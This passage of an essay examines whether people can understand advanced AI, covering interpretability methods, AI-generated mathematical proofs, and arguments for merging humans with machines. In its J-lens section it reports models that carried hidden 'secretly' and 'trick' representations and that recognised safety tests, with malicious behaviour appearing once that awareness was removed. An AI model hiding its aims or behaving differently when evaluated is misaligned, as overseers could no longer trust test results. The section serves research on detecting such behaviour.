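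The theorem does not show that people could never understand human-level software. They might know how every part works, predict nearly all its answers and follow the reasons for any of them, yet still be unable to prove how it would handle a question designed to defeat them. Charlesworth describes the Comprehensibility Theorem as restricting only deductive self-comprehension. Extending it to understanding in general requires what he calls Knuth's Thesis, after the computer scientist Donald Knuth, which holds that fully understanding something requires being able to make deductions about a program that accurately simulates it. Charlesworth takes no position on whether the thesis is true. Yampolskiy cites the theorem in support of incomprehensibility and infers that a system that does not comprehend itself could not explain itself, but a system could fail on one such question and still explain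 everything else it does.

### Measuring how hard something is to comprehend

A measure of how hard something is to comprehend would help. The length of its shortest description, known as its Kolmogorov complexity, is a poor one, as AlphaZero's weights show. In a 1998 paper that Yampolskiy quotes, José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado introduced "k-incomprehensibility" as a formal counterpart to the idea of a good explanation that is hard to learn. The higher a string's k, the harder it is to comprehend. They distinguished this from how far a string can be compressed and how long it takes to compute, and wrote that Kolmogorov complexity measures the amount of information but not the difficulty of understanding it.

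A related measure takes some account of effort. No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, and Insa-Cabrera, Hernandez-Orallo and colleagues (2012), in *The anYnt Project Intelligence Test*, discuss a common substitute, due to the computer scientist Leonid Levin. It is the smallest value, over all programs that produce the string, of

length of the program in bits + log₂(number of steps it takes)

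Suppose a 20-bit program produces a string in 1,024 steps, for a score of 20 + 10 = 30. Someone who didn't know the program could run each of the million or so programs of that length for 1,024 steps, which would take about 2³⁰, or a billion, steps in total. Each extra point doubles the work. Hernández-Orallo used this measure to grade the difficulty of letter sequences that people had to continue in an intelligence test, and found that the results correlated with those of conventional tests.

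Even this misses part of what makes things hard to understand. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. As Charlesworth points out, a program that searches for a counterexample can take fewer than two dozen lines. A student can understand every line, and the program simply runs for ever, but mathematicians took over 350 years to prove that it does. The reason was hard to find, and neither the program's length nor its running time reveals it.

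Levin's measure also has no cutoff above which a string is impossible to comprehend. Every finite string has a finite score, so a string can be too hard only relative to someone's time and skill. A limit in principle would have to come from something other than this kind of difficulty.

### Universal explainers and closed minds

The physicist David Deutsch denies that any machine reasoning is beyond human understanding in principle. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people "universal explainers", meaning that they can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. His argument draws on the universality that Turing had seen in the Analytical Engine. With enough time and storage, any universal computer can do what any other can. Deutsch thinks that human thought is universal in this way, and that a machine could therefore surpass it only in speed or memory, which people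 can make up for with tools such as pencil and paper.

The difficult step is from computing to understanding. A person with enough paper could work through every step of an alien mathematician's thoughts and write down the theorem at the end without grasping why it is true. Deutsch can reply that understanding is also a computation, so a brain could do it too. But if the person only follows instructions that simulate the alien, any understanding seems to belong to the simulated alien. Universality guarantees that a person can reproduce the alien's results, but a further argument is needed to show that the person's own concepts can grow to include the alien's.

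The philosopher Colin McGinn doubts that human minds can grasp everything. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he called a mind cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts could never let it grasp that property or theory. A monkey cannot form the concept of an electron, and people, whose brains also evolved, presumably have limits of their own. McGinn's main example was consciousness. He believed that some natural property of the brain explains it and that human minds are closed to that property.

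Deutsch would answer that monkeys are not universal explainers, so their limits tell us nothing about ours. That seems a fair reply to the comparison, but it assumes that people have become able to grasp any concept, and McGinn has no reason to grant this. Observation is unlikely to settle the matter. If people fail to understand something for a thousand years, Deutsch can say that they need more time, and McGinn can say that they will never succeed. If they do succeed, that would refute only the claim that humans cannot understand that particular thing.

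McGinn's view also applies less directly to a computer than to consciousness. He thought that the explanation of consciousness involves a property nobody can observe or infer. A program on an ordinary computer has no such property, since its designers can inspect every number and repeat every step. If anything about the program is beyond their understanding in principle, it would have to be the concepts needed to make sense of those steps. For example, a person who had never heard of checkmate might trace a chess engine's calculations without understanding their purpose.

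### Unlimited time and the time people have

Near the end of his argument, Yampolskiy comes close to Deutsch when he writes that people will "fail in practice" to comprehend some of a superintelligence's explanations, even if they could understand them in theory, "given infinite time". This is a weaker claim than the one he began with. His comparison of a person's short-term memory, which holds about seven items, with a machine that can remember a trillion is also about practice, since people can write things down and look them up again.

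Deutsch's optimism is likewise about what people could do with unlimited time and memory. A language model with billions of parameters does billions of multiplications for each word it writes, so a thousand-word answer takes trillions of steps. Someone who checked one step a second, day and night, would need nearly 32,000 years to check a single trillion. A million people sharing the work would finish in about twelve days, but each would have seen only a millionth of the calculation and none would know what it was for. Being able to understand the answer eventually doesn't help someone who has to decide tomorrow whether to act on it, which is why Wiener worried about understanding that comes too late.

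However, people usually understand things without going through every step. A physicist can explain the pressure of a gas from the average behaviour of its molecules, without following any of them individually. People could understand a trillion multiplications in the same way if the multiplications had regularities that someone could find and describe. None of these arguments settles whether such regularities exist, so researchers have to look inside the models to find out.

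## What makers understand of today's systems and their results

Researchers looking for regularities in a trained language model can record every number it computes, change any of them, and run the model again. Brain scientists cannot do this with a brain. The hard part is working out what the numbers represent.

### Features and circuits

A language model divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts the next one. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The simplest way to study them is to take one unit, or position in the list, at a time and see which texts activate it. This rarely works, because most units respond to several unrelated things. In 2023 Anthropic researchers described a unit in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

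The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has units, so each concept is spread over many units and each unit serves many concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, meaning patterns of activity across many units that each correspond to one thing. In 2025 Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic published a method called circuit tracing, which finds features and then works out how they affect one another:

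1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record its activations.
2. Train a second network to reproduce what the model's layers compute, using millions of possible features but only a few at a time.
3. For each feature, collect the passages that activate it most strongly and give it a label, such as "Texas", that fits what they have in common.
4. Take one prompt and calculate how far each active feature raises or lowers the later features and the final answer. Drop the weak links and draw the rest as a diagram.
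5. Test the diagram by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

In step 2, training reduces a cost with two parts:

cost = error in reproducing the layers + penalty × activity of the features

Without the penalty, the second network could use thousands of features at once and would be no easier to read than the original.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, applied the method that year to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to make "Austin" more likely. A more direct link also ran from Dallas to Austin. The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had only memorised that Dallas goes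 with Austin, this swap should not have produced "Sacramento".

The method explains one answer quite well but leaves a lot out. In a research model with 18 layers, the second network predicted the same next token as the original for about half of a varied set of texts. Even that figure may overstate the match, since many tokens are easy to predict. To study a single prompt, the researchers add corrections for the remaining difference, and nobody knows what those corrections represent. The method also doesn't explain how the model chooses which earlier words to draw on at each step, which is an important part of the computation. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, people needed a few hours to understand the circuits even for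 prompts of a few dozen words.

### Words that a model does not write

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, that needs no second network. It identifies the words that a set of activations makes the model more likely to write, immediately or later. The method is named after the Jacobian, a table of slopes. These slopes are like the ones in gradient descent, except that they show the effect of changing an activation instead of a weight.

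To build the lens for one layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in that layer's activations would alter the last layer's numbers, at the same token and at all later ones. They averaged these slopes over a thousand prompts. They could then read any activations from that layer with the formula

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here h is the list of activations and J is the table of average slopes. Norm rescales the result, and W is the table the model uses to turn its last layer into a score for every token. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers looked at the words with the highest scores.

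The averaging separates a general tendency to produce a word from an effect that occurs in only one prompt. Suppose a change in the activations raises the score for "spider" with a slope of 5 in one prompt and 0 in the other 999. The average is 0.005, so that one prompt has almost no effect on the lens's output. If the slope is about 2 in most of the prompts, the average will also be about 2, and "spider" can appear near the top of the list.

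When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote the numbers. Their lens, a tool for finding words in a model's internal computation, also detected "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the question nor the answer. In a model the researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens detected "secretly" and "trick". A model's written reasoning doesn't fully show how it produces its answer, so the lens is useful for checking models for hidden aims.

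Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether these representations affect what the model does. With them suppressed, the model could still write fluently and parse its input, but it did poorly on more complex reasoning. In some safety tests, representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional" suggested that the model had detected the test. Removing them could bring out malicious behaviour that had not appeared before. Developers who watch only a model's behaviour may therefore be too optimistic about how it will act outside a test.

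The basic lens can find only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. Apolo, a company that summarised the paper on its blog, wrote that the representations account for a few percent of the variation in the activations. Suppressing them damages reasoning, so that figure doesn't measure their importance, but the lens does miss a great deal of automatic processing. Its list of words also doesn't show how the model uses them. Someone who saw "Texas" on the list would still have to trace the circuit to learn how it led to "Austin".

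The paper's title refers to a theory of consciousness from neuroscience. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop that theory, commented on the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model has experiences.

### Forecasting what a larger model will do

Developers can predict some things about a model without knowing how it works inside. They are good at predicting its average error on the next token, which falls along a smooth curve as they use more computing power in training:

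error = a × C⁻ᵇ + c

Developers can predict a large model's error by fitting a curve to the errors of smaller models trained with different amounts of computing power. The curve levels off at an error that no amount of training removes. Suppose that error is 1, and models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power have errors of 2, 1.8 and 1.64. Each tenfold increase removes a fifth of the error above 1, so a model trained with 1,000 units should have an error of about 1.51. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final error with a curve of this kind, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power.

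Particular abilities are harder to forecast. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's average success on a set of programming problems, but noted that performance on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale. In another test, models had to say whether a bet had been a good decision, regardless of its outcome. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, so anyone extending the earlier results would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but it reversed the trend.

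Some abilities seem to appear suddenly because of how people score them. Suppose a model must get all ten digits of an answer right, and its chance of getting each digit right is independent of the others. If that chance rises from 80 to 90 and then to 99 percent, the share of answers it gets entirely right rises from about 11 to 35 and then to 90 percent. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps arise this way and disappear under a more gradual measure. This helps forecasters who know which smaller skill to measure, but for a task like proving a famous theorem, nobody knows what that skill would be.

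Outside forecasters underestimated progress in mathematics in 2026. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. It is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, people with outstanding forecasting records then gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also a Millennium problem, came on 20 November 2026, whereas the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that one might come in 2050.

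A single surprise doesn't prove that a 10 percent forecast was unreasonable, and developers may have known more than outsiders did. But even developers can't reliably predict success on one set of problems from success on another. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) compared two sets of OpenAI results in *On mass-produced math*. The company had earlier announced a success rate of 45 percent, but in its October release, the model produced claimed full or partial solutions to 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9 percent.

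### What a machine-checked proof establishes

Mathematics provides the best evidence of how well people understand what AI systems produce, because people can often check a mathematical result without understanding it. They use a proof assistant such as Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics in full detail. A person or an AI system writes the definitions, the statement of the theorem and the proof. A small part of Lean called the kernel then checks the proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow from the axioms and earlier steps. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof, so it works even if the author is unreliable.

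Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* addresses the worry that one computer is checking another's work. The proof checker Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Unlike a language model, the kernel also applies fixed logical rules and makes no guesses.

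The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The rule that (a − b) + b = a therefore doesn't always hold, since (3 − 5) + 5 is 5 rather than 3. Someone who forgot this could prove a different theorem from the one they intended, and the kernel would accept it. People still have to check the statement and the definitions it uses, though this is usually far less work than reading the proof.

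A formal proof can also differ from the explanation published with it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the mathematician Anders Hansen and his team found such a difference in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, but the accompanying paper contains something else. OpenAI said its models may have found two distinct proofs. If the two do differ, a reader could not learn from the paper why the checked proof works.

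### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, mostly produced by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reported that most came from one fixed procedure, at an average cost equal to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 percent. OpenAI published the prompts and shortened accounts of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

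About 156 of the 372 main results (42 percent) came with a complete Lean proof. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. People had to check the other results by reading them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 more, though Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics.

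Mathematicians' opinions have varied from manuscript to manuscript. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some of the proofs without Lean verification to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt, of New York University, dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish. Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better.

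Some papers were hard to read even for specialists. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved and tried to read the paper. The colleague said it was so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The model might have had a good idea and only written it up badly, but a reader who can't follow the paper still doesn't learn the idea.

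There were also too many manuscripts. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard, of Imperial College London, looked through 30 related to his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of them had a Lean proof. He said the community would need time to accept the results.

Experts have made the most progress with a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number (one with a real and an imaginary part) and returns another. Riemann proposed in 1859 that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every number for which the function returns zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If none has a real part greater than θ, the usual estimate of the number of primes below x is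 off by at most about x^θ, ignoring smaller factors. For x = 10²⁴, the Riemann hypothesis would limit the error to roughly 10¹².

The "quasi-Riemann hypothesis" is the weaker claim that θ is some fixed number less than 1. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) explains that one OpenAI manuscript claims a limit of 7/8 and another the weaker limit of 11/12. With a limit of 7/8, the error for 10²⁴ could be as large as 10²¹, a billion times larger than under the full hypothesis. A proof would still be a great advance, because nobody had proved any fixed limit below 1.

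According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), human experts had unpacked the AI's proof within two weeks. It connects old concepts in a way nobody had noticed, although mathematicians had long expected that a proof would require new ones. Alexander Dunn, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". By 22 October he believed that the 11/12 manuscript was correct.

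This is a good example of people coming to understand something a machine found, but conditions were unusually favourable. The proof relied partly on techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had pioneered, and both worked on understanding it. Its importance also attracted other number theorists, and someone had edited the write-up to make it easier to read. Most of the other 371 groups of results are unlikely to get as much attention.

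### The Riemann proof and the four-colour theorem

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full Riemann hypothesis working with Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no ordinary paper. Reading the Lean at one line every five seconds, eight hours a day, would take about eight years.

Computers checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes a joint statement from the communities behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, expressing "full confidence" in the proof. They had run several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. They also certified that the statement proved is the actual Riemann hypothesis. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann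 hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

Alpöge does not yet understand every argument in the proof. He wrote that he was presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", and that Claude had far outpaced him near the end. He does know something about how it works. In the letter reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says the proof descends from an argument that Stepanov used for a related problem. He had combined two ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to a similar situation for the full problem.

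The four-colour theorem is the usual precedent for a proof that nobody can read in full, but people understood it better when it appeared. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, who proved it in 1976, could explain their plan in a few sentences. If some maps needed five colours, one of them would have the fewest countries. Appel and Haken showed that this smallest map must contain at least one arrangement of countries from a certain list, but also that it can't contain any of them, because a smaller map would then need five colours too. So there is no such map. The computer's main job was to go through the list, which had well over a thousand arrangements. Other mathematicians later reduced it to 633.

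When Georges Gonthier completed a formal version of the four-colour proof in 2005, mathematicians had known its plan for almost three decades. The Riemann proof was formally checked before it was explained, and people are still trying to work out the explanation. It is also difficult in a different way, because it draws on a great deal of advanced mathematics, whereas a person can follow any one case of the four-colour theorem.

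Alpöge expects a massive simplification of the proof. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that one team has already compressed it to some 76,000 lines, which would take about two weeks to read at the same pace. One person could do that, though reading the lines would not be enough to understand them. A short proof may not exist, however. Decades of work on the four-colour theorem did not produce a generally accepted proof that people could check by hand.

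### What chess players learned from AlphaZero

Games allow a more direct test of whether people can learn what a machine has found, because researchers can measure how well people play before and after being taught. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, which had learned chess through self-play, and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, three rated between 2700 and 2800 and one between 2600 and 2700.

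The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's network that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it considered and rejected, preferring patterns that involved few of the network's numbers. They kept a concept only if another AI system could learn it from examples, and if patterns from AlphaZero's own games described it better than patterns from human games did. Of the concepts that met the first requirement, 27 percent failed the second.

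The researchers had some evidence that AlphaZero's games contained something human games did not. In one late layer of the network, activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for positions from AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for positions from human games, though the positions themselves were about equally varied. But a direction in a network need not be an idea that anyone can use, so the researchers turned to the grandmasters.

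Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. He then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each test | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
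| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, though the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before.

In one puzzle, the natural move was to develop a bishop to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, to provoke the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the good one. This took an extra move, but the pawn advance weakened the opponent's king. In one line, AlphaZero could then give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. The grandmaster missed the idea at first but called it "clever" after seeing the calculations. He solved none of the four puzzles for this concept in the first test and two of four in the last.

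Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero often combines familiar ideas in ways that break the usual rules of good play. If so, the grandmasters were learning new ways to combine ideas they already knew, which would help explain why they needed so few examples. The researchers also selected the knowledge for being teachable, so the study does not show how much of AlphaZero's skill people could learn.

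The results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence because the study used so few people and puzzles. No comparison group practised without AlphaZero's calculations, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the last test. But the scoring may also have hidden some learning, because the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the last test and then chose another.

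### Go players after AlphaGo

Research on Go covers far more people over a much longer period. AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published a study of more than 5.8 million moves made by professional players between 1950 and 2021. They used a Go program stronger than any human to estimate each player's chance of winning after the move played and after the move the program would have chosen. A smaller difference meant a better decision. For example, if a player's move left a 48 percent chance of winning and the program's move would have given 52 percent, the difference was 4 percentage points.

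The players' decisions improved significantly after programs surpassed them. They also played more moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these new moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggested that the programs prompted players to give up traditional strategies and explore.

The study had no control group of players unaffected by AlphaGo, so other changes in professional Go may have contributed to the improvement. Players can also improve by memorising a program's recommendations with little understanding of why they are good. But many new situations come up in a game, and players have to handle those without help.

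In both games, people learned from systems that remained stronger than they were. They could do so because the programs would evaluate any position as often as a player asked. A student can try his own move, see how the program refutes it, and try another. Mathematicians can learn from a machine's proof similarly, by changing an assumption and seeing where the proof fails, but each attempt may take much longer.

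### Catching up or falling behind

People's understanding of these systems may be catching up. Researchers can now find the step from Dallas to Texas inside a model and change it, number theorists quickly worked out the quasi-Riemann proof, and chess and Go players have learned from programs they cannot beat. None of these cases suggests that people could not, in principle, understand the machine's reasoning. But people chose most of these cases because they were promising or important, so they do not show how often an ordinary attempt to understand a machine's result would succeed.

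The other reading is that the gap is widening, because machines produce results faster than people can understand them. If a team of specialists needed two weeks to understand each of OpenAI's 372 groups of results, it would take about 14 years to get through them all. Fifty teams could finish in about 15 weeks, but few people know enough about any one of the subjects to join a team. On 26 October, less than three weeks after the release, OpenAI announced solutions to three more long-standing problems. One of the proofs was 1,147 pages long, and the company withheld it while a committee of five physicists considered it.

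Both readings can be correct, since one concerns how many results people understand and the other what share. Suppose people understand 90 of 100 new results one year and 300 of 1,000 the next. They understand more than three times as many in the second year, but their share has fallen from 90 to 30 percent. This is progress for mathematicians who want to learn more mathematics, but people who have to rely on all 1,000 results are worse off unless they can check the ones they don't understand.

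AI systems can now translate ordinary mathematical proofs into the language of Lean, a proof assistant. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* described this in November as a change to mathematics itself. Such translations could mean that fewer results depend on a human reader to confirm they are correct. AI systems could also write the explanations people need, and a reader could use Lean to check each step of a shorter proof.

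Most work outside mathematics has no equivalent of Lean, and people may wait months to learn whether a language model's advice about a treatment or a business plan was good. Knowing how the model reached its advice would therefore be more useful than it is in mathematics, but circuit tracing and the J-lens still leave much of that process unexplained. Researchers could ask an AI system to explain another model's circuits, but no kernel could certify the explanation, so they would have to test it by experiment, as they did when they swapped a model's representation of Texas for that of California.

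## The case for merging humans with machines

If machines produce results faster than people can understand them, people could slow the machines down or speed themselves up. The case for merging is an argument for speeding people up:

1. People can control a machine only if they understand what it is doing in time to step in, so their understanding has to develop as fast as its performance.
2. People fall behind because information passes slowly between their brains and their computers.
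3. A direct connection between brain and computer would remove that limit.
4. People should therefore merge with AI, or it will leave them behind.

Wiener offered the first premise in 1960 as a warning about automation, and did not recommend connecting brains to machines. The other steps come mostly from entrepreneurs who build or promote brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), devices that read signals from the brain into a computer, write signals into the brain, or do both.

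### Understanding that comes too late

Wiener argued that even if people can eventually understand any machine, it may finish its task long before they understand it, so their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He wrote that to prevent disasters, people's understanding of a machine should in general develop at the same pace as its performance.

He compared this to driving a car into a wall. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres a second, so a driver who takes a second and a half to react travels about 42 metres before braking. If she first sees the wall from 30 metres away, she will hit it no matter how well she understands cars.

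To control a machine, people need timely information about it as well as the ability to act. Wiener described patients with ataxia, whose muscles may be healthy but who can't stand up because they get no signals from their muscles and tendons about their body's position. Someone who has an off switch but no timely information about the machine has much the same problem. Wiener thought trouble arises whenever two controllers work together at very different speeds, whichever is faster. That applies to merging too, since a brain joined to a computer would still be slower than the computer.

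The premise is strongest for actions that people cannot undo or delay. OpenAI could safely withhold a proof while physicists considered it, but a machine that trades shares or defends a network against intruders may be useless if it has to wait for human approval. Even where waiting is possible, a company that waits may lose business to faster competitors.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Its estimate was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. That is at least eight doublings in about three years. If a reviewer can check work twice as fast as she could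 do it herself, she would have needed less than two minutes to check a task of the length estimated for GPT-4, and would now need at least a full working day. She could check a proof written in Lean much faster, but she would still need a long time to understand it.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to produce these figures, so they deserve some caution. It also found no sustained doubling of the pace of its research due to AI. The two findings are compatible, because Claude can take over work from people without doubling the company's overall pace. The first finding supports Wiener's argument, since people may lose their grasp of work they no longer lead even if it goes no faster than before, but the second means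 they have more time to catch up than the 26 percent alone would suggest.

The figures support the claim that performance is rising quickly, but they can't show how far human understanding has fallen behind, because nobody has a similar measure of how fast it is growing.

### The slow connection between brain and computer

The second premise is that people are slow because of how they exchange information with machines. At a typical 250 words a minute, a person needs 6 hours and 40 minutes to read a 100,000-word report. Typing a report that long at 40 words a minute takes nearly 42 hours. A computer can receive the same text from another computer in a fraction of a second.

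Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, argues for merging mainly as a way to keep up with AI. He has said that people are already partly machine because they carry their phones everywhere, but that the connection is far too slow, especially when they send information with their thumbs. When he presented Neuralink's technology in 2019, he said that even benign AI would leave people behind, but that with a fast enough connection they could "go along for the ride". Neuralink's current devices are medical. According to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, people with paralysis and the nerve disease ALS have received the company's implants and use them to control computers by thought.

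Trent McConaghy, an entrepreneur who works on AI and blockchains, has set out the third premise in the most detail. In a slide presentation, McConaghy, in *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, describes a silicon "co-brain" with at least 100 times the storage and computing power of a biological one. At first it would add little to what its owner can do, because so little information could pass between the two. As the connection improved, the silicon part would catch up with the biological part and then far surpass it. He expects this to happen in stages:

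1. People start with devices that need no surgery, such as smart glasses, eye trackers and headphones that pick up brain signals.
2. Users want better performance, partly because others with medical implants already have it.
3. Governments allow healthy people to have implants, either because they fear AI or because smaller countries have gone first.
4. Each generation of devices carries more information than the last, until most of a person's thinking happens in silicon.

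His examples for the early stages are modest. A user might send a friend a message by thinking it and read the reply as subtitles on a pair of glasses, or record everything through a camera in the glasses and look it up later. Two friends could converse in pictures, with an AI system drawing what each has in mind. These abilities would be convenient, but they would not by themselves enable a person to understand what a superintelligence was doing.

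Both premises assume that the connection is the bottleneck. *We have to Upgrade*, an online forum discussion, includes the objection that people are limited by how fast they think, not by how fast they communicate. Someone reading a difficult proof usually stops to work something out, and would stop at the same place if the text arrived directly in their brain.

### From ordinary tools to uploading

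Proponents use "merging" to mean very different things. In his 2017 essay *The Merge*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that it could mean plugging electrodes into our brains or just becoming "really close friends with a chatbot". He thought the merge had begun a few years earlier, because phones were directing what people did and social media feeds were determining how they felt. McConaghy similarly suggests that a bicycle or a keyboard becomes part of the person who uses it. By such a broad definition, nearly everyone has already merged, and proponents who use it are not recommending anything new.

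The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed a closer partnership than ordinary tool use in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, published in March 1960, two months before Wiener's article. He had recorded how he spent his working time and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent hours plotting graphs so that he could compare them, then saw the answer in seconds. Licklider wanted people to set the goals and judge the results while computers did the routine work in between, fast enough to keep up a conversation. He pointed out that with the methods of the day, a military commander would have to take each question to a programmer, and the battle would be over before he had his answer. He accepted that machines might eventually do the thinking alone, and said the partnership might last 10 years or 500.

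In Licklider's partnership, the brain and the computer work closely together but remain two systems with separate jobs. An implant doesn't automatically change that. A paralysed man who uses one to move a cursor has a new way to use a tool, just as if he had regained the use of his hand. He would be merging with the computer only if signals passed in both directions so freely that it took part in his thinking.

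The futurist Ray Kurzweil expects tiny robots in the brain to connect the neocortex, the outer layer that people use for language and planning, to an artificial neocortex running on remote computers. People would then think with both, as they now think with different parts of one brain. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* predicted human-level AI around 2029 and an essentially complete merger around 2045 (Fortune, 2026). If those dates held, people would spend about 16 years catching up with machines that had already reached human level and kept improving.

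Uploading, which means running a person's mind on a computer, goes further. *Research direction be the AGI you want to see in the world*, which describes itself as highly speculative, suggests a gradual route. Surgeons would put electrodes into a brain and connect them to an artificial neural network, which would learn to predict the brain's activity and to produce activity in it. If the network did this well enough, it could presumably take over more and more of the brain's work. The person would be merged with the machine during this process, but no biological brain would remain at the end.

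| Form | What the computer does | Is it merging? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools | Answers when the user asks | No |
| Licklider's partnership | Does the routine work between a person's decisions | No, though the two work closely |
| Implant | Reads brain signals, writes them, or both | Only if the computer takes part in thinking |
| Kurzweil's added cortex | Works as another part of the brain | Yes |
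| Uploading | Runs the whole mind | During a gradual transition, but not afterwards |

These forms also differ in how they could help with Wiener's problem. A partnership or a simple implant can save a person time, as a faster brake pedal would. Only the last two would help the person understand things faster, and nobody knows how to build them.

### Altman and McConaghy on the alternatives

Altman's essay gives a reason for merging that has little to do with speed. He expected superhuman AI to arrive unless people destroyed themselves first. If two species both want to be the dominant one, he argued, they will come into conflict, so it would be better for everyone to be on one team whose members care about each other. He called a merge "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative, in his view, was that people would serve as the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then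 fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software.)

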